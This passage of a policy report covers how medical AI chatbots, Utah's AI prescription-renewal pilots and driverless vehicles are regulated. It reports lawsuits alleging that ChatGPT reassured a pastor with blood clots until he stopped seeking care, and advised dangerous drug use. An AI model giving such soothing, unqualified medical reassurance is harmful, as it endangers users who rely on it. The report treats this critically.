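| Sold as a device | The FDA, for the stated use | Whoever the cleared design names, often a clinician who sets limits | The maker, and the clinician for her own decisions |
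| Used by a doctor | No regulator, if it meets the four conditions | The doctor | Mainly the doctor, to the patient and the licensing board |
| Used directly by a patient | No regulator; the company tests its own model | The patient | Unsettled; the company's terms point to the user, and courts have yet to decide |

In a doctor's office, the doctor is the licensed intermediary between the software and the patient. She can examine him and order tests, and she will probably notice if the software misses something obvious. A patient who uses the software at home gets the same answer without these safeguards.

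On paper, the law is stricter about chatbots for patients than about software for doctors. The Cures Act exemption for decision support covers only advice to health professionals, and the FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Yet general chatbots answer patients' questions every day without clearance. Their makers can argue that they built a tool for general use and did not intend it to diagnose anyone, which is plausible for a chatbot with many unrelated uses but less so for a product with "health" in its name. The FDA also has other policies for leaving low-risk patient software alone.

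### Health products from the large AI companies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. It lets users upload medical records and receive personalized health advice, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*. OpenAI says the product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. In the same month, Anthropic announced that paying American users could connect their health records to Claude. Anthropic also directs people to professionals for personal guidance.

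These descriptions keep the companies closer to the exempt side of the device rules, but the products make the descriptions harder to believe. Someone who uploads his blood results wants to know what they mean for him. OpenAI's general usage rules forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, which is awkward for a service that reads a user's own records. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on the Introduction of ChatGPT Health* (2026) dismissed the launch as a business move by a company struggling to cover its costs. The group sues chatbot makers, so its hostility is unsurprising, but OpenAI's motive matters less than whether the product gives good advice.

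### The Florida pastor's lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on July 22, 2026 (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). He had asked ChatGPT about dizzy spells that once made him stop mid-sermon. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) reports that the chatbot gradually stopped recommending that he see a doctor, told him that his symptoms were "not something dangerous" and added that God had not designed his body "to endlessly fail." He spent weeks in a recliner. In July 2025 he went to the hospital, where doctors found blood clots in both lungs.

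Winters brings eight claims, including negligence, violations of California's consumer protection and privacy laws, and the unauthorized practice of medicine. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The court will have to consider the answers he got from ChatGPT over those months, what he would have done without it, and how far he was entitled to rely on it.

The claim about practicing medicine goes further than Pennsylvania's suit over Emilie, the Character.AI character that invented a license number. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, Winters's lawyers object to the advice itself and its authoritative tone, and they mention no false claim to a license. If they win on this point, training a chatbot to say it is not a doctor would not be enough to protect a company.

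Winters wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*. The request for a halt is the weaker part of his case, because ChatGPT Health did not exist when he fell ill, and he was using ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-4o. His lawyers also want the courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician.

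The parents of Sam Nelson had already accused OpenAI of unlicensed practice in May, before the suit that press reports called the first of its kind. They say ChatGPT advised their son to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based drug, and he died after combining the two with alcohol. OpenAI replies that the conversations took place on a version it has since withdrawn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. In October, another family sued over the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. Florida's government filed its own suit on June 1, citing dangerous medical advice among other harms, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

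No ruling in Winters's case had been reported by early December 2026. California's Judicial Council has brought several GPT-4o lawsuits from different counties before one San Francisco court, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. It is unclear whether Winters's case is among them.

### State laws on AI clinicians

Some states have passed new laws on AI health claims instead of relying on courts to apply old licensing laws. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care, and lets the professional licensing boards enforce the ban. A 2025 Nevada law forbids companies to claim that their AI can provide mental or behavioral health care. Laws like these would apply to Emilie, but a company can avoid them by dropping the claim, just as it could avoid a suit like Pennsylvania's.

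Illinois went further in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy there, and the professional may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. AI may help with tasks such as scheduling and notes. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

The Illinois law appears to forbid Limbic's Unpacked, an AI therapist supervised by licensed clinicians, and it is not clear that FDA clearance would change that. The law does not cover self-help materials that make no claim to offer therapy, so the maker of a general chatbot can argue that its product is allowed. If that argument succeeds, the law could let people in Illinois discuss depression with an unsupervised chatbot while preventing them from having a session with a supervised one.

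### The case for and against review

The best argument for keeping this software outside the device rules is that it gives people quick access to health information. Someone waiting three weeks for an appointment may need an answer that night, and the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine or nothing. Most health questions are also low-risk, such as whether to take a pill with food. Requiring FDA clearance for every version of a general chatbot would be slow, and the company might replace the model before the review was finished.

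Another argument against licensing chatbots is free speech. Nobody needs a license to publish a medical textbook, and in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the US Supreme Court declined to give professionals' speech less protection as a separate category. But the court left states free to regulate professional conduct that involves speech. Also, unlike a textbook, which gives every reader the same information, a chatbot answers one person about his own symptoms and can keep reassuring him for months.

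Winters's account, if it is accurate, also suggests that a review would have to examine whole conversations. ChatGPT apparently recommended a doctor at first but stopped doing so as the conversation went on. A test that asked the model a thousand separate medical questions might have given it a good score and missed this problem.

Neither side can say how often chatbots help or harm people. Device makers must report injuries to the FDA, but the wellness policy waives that duty, and companies that treat their chatbots as outside the device rules do not report them. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because someone persuaded by a chatbot to get to the hospital in time has no reason to sue. Requiring the largest chatbot companies to report serious injuries would cost far less than clearing each model, and regulators would learn whether clearance is worth requiring.

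## Utah's waiver for AI prescription renewals

A company can often argue that its health chatbot only gives information, but that argument fails when the chatbot issues a prescription, because a pharmacist dispenses the drug based on it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that state and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed medical professionals. In recent years Utah has widened this group to include nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants, all of whom are people who can train, pass examinations and lose a license.

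In January 2026, Utah announced that a chatbot from the start-up Doctronic would renew prescriptions in the state. Two state agencies agreed not to enforce the rules that the chatbot would otherwise break, but the state did not license it.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox open to AI products in any field. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. In medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which oversees doctors' licenses.

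Doctronic already ran a free health chatbot and sold $39 video visits with doctors, more than 100 of them in Utah. The company and the two agencies signed a 12-month contract in October 2025, and the state published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). The contract lets Doctronic's AI authorize renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the division promises not to act against the company for unlicensed practice. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules, so Doctronic does not have to produce a medical record for each patient. Other laws still apply, including federal law and the patient's right to sue. The state may end the agreement at any time for any reason.

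One of the promises protects the licensed physician whose name appears on every renewal. The division agreed not to discipline a provider simply for being the named prescriber, as long as she does not deal with the patient directly. The office tells the public that the licensing standards for professionals in its pilots are "untouched," which is hard to reconcile with this promise. If the Doctronic pilot reaches its last phase, a doctor will be the named prescriber on many renewals that she never sees.

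### From the request to the pharmacy

A patient who has run out of refills for a drug such as blood pressure tablets creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else the patient takes and whether their health has changed. If the answers fit its guidelines, it can send the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as the work of an AI. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor. The fee is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore.

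The AI may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control pills and allergy tablets. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. It also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). However, in the same memo the office proposes that Doctronic have recent laboratory results before renewing three blood thinners and a diuretic, all of which were on the list.

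The agreement has three phases. A Utah doctor must approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewals itself and doctors review every one afterward. After that, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must measure how often doctors agree with the AI, among other things, but the agreement sets no passing score.

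The office has since tightened the first step. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions within each group of drugs before that group can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, the whole list can advance only after 2,250 prescriptions. The change matters most for riskier drugs such as blood thinners, which under the old rule could have moved to automatic renewal after 250 people renewed allergy tablets without trouble.

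The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic tried to limit that right in its terms of service. The company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," denied any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office objected in its May 6 memo, about four months into the pilot, reasoning that Doctronic exercises the kind of judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. The office now bars participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and requires them to insure or self-insure against AI errors.

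Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice insurance policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says courts have not worked out who is liable for an AI's mistakes, mostly because no one has brought the question to them. The policy is less useful to an injured patient if she cannot establish that someone is liable.

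### The first five months

In May, the state published early results from the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The second doctor usually thought the first had been too careful, so at least one doctor agreed with 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

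Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor accepted about 65 of these, the second accepted about four more, and neither accepted the last two. Of the 28 requests that the AI referred to doctors, the doctors judged that about nine did not need their attention. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

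The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. Second doctors reviewed only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so their review could raise the score but never lower it. A fairer check would have included some cases in which the first doctor agreed with the AI. The 91% figure is a better guide. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. On this evidence, the AI's decisions are about as good as a doctor's when both have the same information.

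But the doctors were judging information that the AI had collected. A patient on a blood thinner may not know that black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the patient doesn't mention them and the AI doesn't ask, the reviewer will see no problem in the file and approve the renewal. Agreement rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI interviews patients. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to advance. The state has since started an independent review.

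After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its AI and its doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk." Outside testers found potential weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, although the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because a doctor authorized every renewal, this safety record covers the AI and the doctors together and cannot show what would have happened without the doctors.

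Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but does not give the number of cases. A small sample can easily miss rare harms. If 250 renewals produced no serious injuries, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously injured, the rate could still be about 1 in 400, which is high for tablets that millions of people take every day.

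The office also had no robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later phases. Before the launch, the main published evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care visits by Doctronic's own scientists. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of visits, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. No independent scientist had reviewed the study, and it tested diagnosis, which the pilot forbids, rather than renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the program started.

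### The complaint that the state bypassed the medical board

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised two independent objections, that nobody had consulted it and that renewals need a clinician's judgment.

The board learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. Its chairman, Alan Smith, told Perrone that he and his colleagues heard about it from the news, and that the state's message was essentially "no, you don't have a say in it."

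The directors of the two agencies answered the next day and refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they did not dispute the board's account of when it found out, but said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that, under Utah's open-meetings law, the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

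The state has the better legal argument, because the division that regulates doctors signed the agreement and the state medical board has no veto. But under the agreement, Doctronic's results were to go to the board, so it is odd that nobody told the board before the launch.

Consulting the board earlier would probably also have kept at least flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat, off the drug list. The clinicians who reviewed the list before launch persuaded the state to drop several drugs, but flecainide stayed on. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the list, the office proposed removing flecainide and adding checks for blood thinners and steroids. The list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The office now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board and shows it new proposals.

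### The complaint about safety

The board's letter describes each renewal as a chance to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Without these checks, a patient can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Smith, a family physician, said he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. A blood thinner that was safe can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

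In their reply, the directors relied on the fact that a doctor approves every renewal in the first phase. This is a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension but a weak one to the underlying worry, since the pilot is designed to remove that approval.

The office gave a fuller answer in its May memo, which compared Doctronic with the ways people already get renewals. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each one. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorization. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, uses the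 same figure but attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription, so even a perfect renewal service would not solve most of it.

The office also explained why the comparison is incomplete. The chatbot cannot see the patient, as a pharmacist or an emergency doctor can. Past test results and blood pressure readings also matter most in long-term illness, but Surescripts shows only which drugs a patient collected. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or hold a telehealth visit, but decided that this would shut out too many people. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other, and record the reasons of those who refuse.

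The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and students, wrote to the board on June 25, urging it to oppose automatic renewals until independent evidence showed they were safe. The College wanted physician oversight to continue even then. It argued that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself establish safety, and warned that reviewers may come to trust the AI's recommendations too much, which would raise the agreement rate.

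Others took firmer positions. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board's call for suspension. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' fears for their income. Doctors and Doctronic both have money at stake, but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot will notice that a patient is bleeding.

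Much of the disagreement arises because the physicians compare Doctronic with a doctor who uses the renewal to reassess the patient, while the state compares it with waiting for a renewal. Utah could find out which better describes ordinary care by comparing outcomes for patients who renew through Doctronic with those for similar patients who renew through their usual clinics, but the agreement does not provide for such a comparison group.

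### The FDA's restraint

Utah can waive only its own rules. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave its regulation to the states, but some experts told Perrone that it affects medical decisions directly enough to fall under the FDA. The executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

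The FDA's exemption for software that advises doctors applies only if a professional can review the basis for each recommendation. Doctronic could try to argue that its first phase meets that condition. The argument would be much harder to make in the last phase, when patients get most renewals without a doctor seeing them first.

The FDA has nevertheless signaled that it will leave the pilot alone, at least under the current administration. A spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots but wanted to encourage innovation while keeping safety central. The FDA has made no public commitment to Doctronic comparable to the more formal forbearance it gave Limbic's AI therapist, and it could change its mind.

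### Legion Health and the pilots after it

Utah next approved Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excluded benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and the AI must hand a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. Utah has also approved a third company, August AI, for renewals.

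In October, Nolla Health went beyond renewals. Its AI may write first prescriptions for acne after a questionnaire and a face scan from five angles. Prices start at $4.99 a month. The company describes this as the first time a US state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
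|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Start acne treatment |
| Doctor approves every prescription first | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every prescription afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | 10% a month, plus escalations and side effects |
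| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

The later agreements are stricter in that they state what counts as passing. Doctronic's early score of 91% would have failed both tests, and even its more generous figure of 97% would have failed Legion's. Nolla must also have no serious adverse events before it can move on. The office now plans to send new proposals to outside evaluators for clinical and technical vetting.

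Mello warned in the spring about scope creep, in which officials agree to one narrow use of AI and soon end up with much broader use. When Utah introduced the Doctronic pilot, it reassured the public that the AI would not issue new prescriptions. Nine months later, another company's AI had permission to do so, starting with acne creams. These are low-risk, and the office puts this kind of pilot in a separate category that gets closer scrutiny.

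Under its sandbox, Utah gave its first waiver for clinical AI to a start-up and kept it in place after the medical board objected. This does not fit the complaint that licensing protects incumbents. But each waiver covers one named company, so a competitor with the same software may not use it until the state approves its application too. State officials told the medical board that they had about 40 proposals to evaluate. Two large incumbents, the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on to the state's experiment by October, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

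Other states have the legal means to follow Utah. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has been in talks with regulators in Arizona and Wyoming. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas and predicts similar disputes between agencies there. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have gone further by proposing permanent licensing for AI medical services.

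Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. In its FAQ at the time, the office said it still had to decide whether to continue the pilot. The office may grant a pilot up to two one-year extensions, although Doctronic's agreement mentions only one. When a waiver ends, the old rule applies again, and renewing a prescription without a license becomes unlawful conduct unless the legislature has changed the law.

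## Driverless vehicles under rules written for human drivers

Doctronic needed a waiver because Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Federal vehicle law has no such rule about driving. NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states regulate taxi services and drivers, the latter through licenses, traffic laws and insurance requirements. Driving software is both part of the vehicle and the driver, but NHTSA has little experience judging drivers, and the states usually do so by giving a person an eye test and a short drive.

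The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are NHTSA's requirements for new vehicles. With limited exceptions, a vehicle must meet every applicable standard before anyone may sell it or put it into interstate commerce, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). Under a system called self-certification, carmakers certify compliance without prior approval, and NHTSA investigates if a certified vehicle appears not to comply.

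Carmakers therefore have more freedom than the makers of most AI medical devices, who need FDA clearance before selling their products. Self-certification suits ordinary cars fairly well because the standards mostly describe tests that others can repeat. If a company certifies that its car stops within a certain distance, NHTSA can buy one and test it.

None of the standards tests how well anyone drives, but they were written on the assumption that a human would be driving. The brake standard, FMVSS 135, states, "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." A car driven by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive in place of a person, can satisfy this rule if it has a brake pedal, even if nobody presses it. A car with the same ADS but no pedal would break the rule.

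### Waymo's cars with steering wheels

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, installs its automated driving system in cars with steering wheels and pedals. Its current fleet meets the federal safety standards, so it needs no exemption. TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* contrasts Waymo with Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheels or pedals and need federal approval.

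The best-established robotaxi company in the United States therefore began carrying the public without any federal test of its driving. This resembles grandfathering in the loose sense, where permission for an older product covers a new one. The certification was designed for cars with human drivers, but it remains valid when the car operates without one.

Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA can still require a recall for a safety defect, including one in software, even if the vehicle breaks no standard. Waymo and Zoox have both recalled software that was already in use on public roads. Waymo did so in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Zoox did so because of how its vehicles behaved in heavy smoke.

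Waymo's published crash comparisons show far fewer injuries per mile for its cars than for human drivers in the same cities. This is good evidence, though it comes from Waymo, which chose to collect and publish it. The federal standards would not have kept a much worse driving system off the road, provided the car had the required equipment, such as a brake pedal.

### Zoox's route to an exemption

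Zoox, which Amazon owns, designed its vehicle for passengers only. It can travel in either direction and has no driving controls. In July 2022, the company announced that it had certified the vehicle as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA (2025) described Zoox as "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the vehicle when it could have sought an exemption.

NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification in September 2022 and opened an audit the following March. The agency inspected two vehicles, and its December 2024 report listed "multiple apparent noncompliances." In a letter to the agency, Zoox continued to defend its certification as a good-faith reading of the standards. But it acknowledged NHTSA's position that even a driverless vehicle needs certain hand and foot controls and aids to human vision, such as wipers and mirrors.

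In June 2025 Zoox changed course and asked for a demonstration exemption, which lets a company run noncompliant vehicles for research or display. NHTSA had opened this program to American-built vehicles just two months earlier, and in August it announced Zoox's exemption as the first of its kind. Under the exemption, Zoox could not earn money from rides, needed separate permission for each additional vehicle, and had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles met the federal standards.

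NHTSA closed its audit on the day it granted the exemption. It never issued a final decision on whether Zoox's certification had been unlawful, so the question was still open when Tesla raised it a year later.

To charge passengers, Zoox needed a different permission, a Part 555 exemption, which temporarily allows a company to build and sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every standard. Zoox applied on one of four possible legal grounds, which required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complied. NHTSA also had to find that the exemption was consistent with the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, the law that authorizes the standards.

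Zoox applied for the exemption on August 22, 2025. NHTSA published the application for comment in March 2026 and announced its approval on July 30. The exemption covers parts of eight standards. The table combines the list in NHTSA's decision (2026) with Motor1's description of the waived features in *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*.

| Standard | Subject | What Zoox does not have to meet |
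|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 103 | Windshield defrosting and defogging | Defroster requirements |
| FMVSS 104 | Windshield wiping and washing | Wiper requirements |
| FMVSS 108 | Lights and reflectors | Some lighting rules |
| FMVSS 111 | Rear visibility | Rules on mirrors and the view behind |
| FMVSS 135 | Brakes | The manual brake control |
| FMVSS 201 | Protection from impacts inside the vehicle | Sun visor rules |
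| FMVSS 205 | Glass | Limits on windshield abrasion and distortion |
| FMVSS 208 | Crash protection | Placement of airbag warning labels |

Most of these features help a person see the road, so they are of little use in a vehicle that nobody inside can drive. A scratched windshield has little effect on an ADS with its sensors on the outside. The exemption from the crash-protection standard covers warning labels, which normally go on the sun visor that Zoox left out. Zoox must still meet the rest of that standard.

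Zoox's exemption runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028, and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to Carrier Management (2026), Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road. NHTSA will also issue Operational Authorizations that set terms for the service, and it may update and expand them as the technology matures. An ordinary carmaker faces no comparable conditions once it has certified a vehicle.

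### What the exemption left untested

Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA as writing in the decision that there are no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. NHTSA added that, in deciding whether to grant an exemption, it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance."

The legal test required NHTSA to compare Zoox's vehicle with one that meets all the standards, and those standards set no requirements for the driver's skill. The agency can measure whether the robotaxi stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. But it has no benchmark for how reliably the software notices a child stepping out between parked cars, because no standard sets one for people or machines.

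NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's vehicle systems exceed the performance that the waived rules require. He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would operate appropriately. The agency uses the reporting duties and Operational Authorizations to do this.

Zoox's application described its automated driving system, and NHTSA asked follow-up questions. Only redacted versions of the answers are public. The agency therefore knows a good deal about Zoox's software, certainly more than it knew about Waymo's from the certification of Waymo's cars. But it did not measure the software against a minimum standard, and it holds that it could not have required one.

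The agency's authority may be less limited than it appears. The Safety Act also requires an exemption to be in the public interest, and NHTSA stated in its March notice that it can set terms to ensure this. A stricter agency might have used that requirement to ask for evidence of safe driving. NHTSA currently prefers to let the vehicles run and adjust the terms. This lets it respond to problems, but Zoox did not have to prove first that its vehicles drive safely.

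The exemption's cap of 2,500 vehicles a year suits this approach. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Zoox's demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles would need about 52 years to do this if each vehicle covered 50,000 miles a year. At the same mileage, a fleet of 2,500 vehicles in the first year and 5,000 in the second could finish within the exemption. A larger fleet produces evidence sooner but also exposes more people to a system whose safety is still uncertain, and the cap is a reasonable compromise between the two. Congress didn't design it for that purpose, though, since the same limit would apply to a carmaker with a novel headlamp.

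### Tesla's certification of the Cybercab

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its two-seat Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. Like Zoox's vehicle, the Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and Tesla certified, as Zoox did in 2022, that its vehicle met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, the day the service began.

NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), which opened the audit, gives an estimated population of 1,000 vehicles, though Tesla had put only a small number into service by then. The agency wants to examine the data behind the certification and the extent to which Tesla decided that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. Condon (2026) reports in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators investigate only the certifications they think may break the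 rules.

Tesla has a strong commercial reason to avoid an exemption. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and a Part 555 exemption would limit the company to 2,500 a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) notes that if Tesla's certification survives, the company could gain a huge advantage over Zoox.

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
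|---|---|---|---|
| Human controls | Steering wheel and pedals | None | None permanently attached |
| Federal basis | Cars that meet the standards | Part 555 exemption | Tesla's own certification, under audit |
| Federal limit on numbers | None | 2,500 a year for two years | None |
| Federal pass mark for the driving | None | None | None |

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, but NHTSA's questions suggest the argument the agency expects. A standard for how a driver operates the brakes assumes that there is a driver. If the vehicle will never have one, the requirement does not apply, so the maker can truthfully certify that the vehicle meets all *applicable* standards. On this view, Tesla would be following the rules as they were intended, since nobody in the 1990s wanted to require a brake pedal in a vehicle without a driver.

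The argument works better for some standards than for others. In 2016, NHTSA told Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, that for several standards it would treat the driving system as the "driver" of a car without human controls. It refused to do so for the foot brake because the text calls for a foot control, and said the agency would have to change the rule or grant an exemption. In 2022, NHTSA amended its crash-protection standards to account for vehicles without driving controls, which would have been unnecessary if rules that make no sense for driverless vehicles automatically stopped applying to them.

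Tesla might also claim that the Cybercab met the standards with a pedal attached. The audit document describes the cars as lacking "permanently attached" controls, and the agency has asked whether Tesla used temporary ones. Federal law prohibits manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative. If Tesla fitted a brake pedal for certification and then removed it, it would have to explain how that differs from removing the airbags after a crash test.

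On September 10, NHTSA put these questions to Tesla in a Special Order, a legal demand for sworn answers, with 21 requests. According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA asked for any evidence that the vehicles fail a standard, including the results of tests that Tesla considers invalid. It also quoted the foot-control rule and asked how the Cybercab satisfies it. Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026) reports penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully. In the order, NHTSA also reminded Tesla that a company may not certify a vehicle if, using reasonable care, it has "reason to know the certificate is false or misleading."

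Tesla asked NHTSA for eight more weeks to reply after the first deadline of September 30, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. The public version of Tesla's reply is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA had announced no finding by November 6, when Rivers (2026) reported on the exchange in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

Some secrecy is normal, because test results and designs can help a competitor. Zoox also withheld parts of its application, but it filed redacted copies that the public could read and comment on. A company's argument that a published rule does not apply to it seems harder to justify as a trade secret. NHTSA requires companies to justify claims of confidentiality, so it may still reject this one, at least in part.

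EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026) reports that Tesla intends to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, although Musk expects the company to keep most of them. Private sales would make any later remedy harder because Tesla would have to find individual owners and persuade them to cooperate. Zoox keeps its whole fleet and could withdraw it quickly.

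If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates a standard, Tesla would normally have to recall it and fix the fault for free. Fitting a working brake pedal to a car designed without one would be expensive and would serve no purpose unless someone could also steer. Tesla could ask the agency to rule that the fault has no consequence for safety, which would excuse it from the recall, or it could apply for an exemption as Zoox did. It would be cheaper for Tesla if NHTSA changed the standard.

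### The rewrite of the standards

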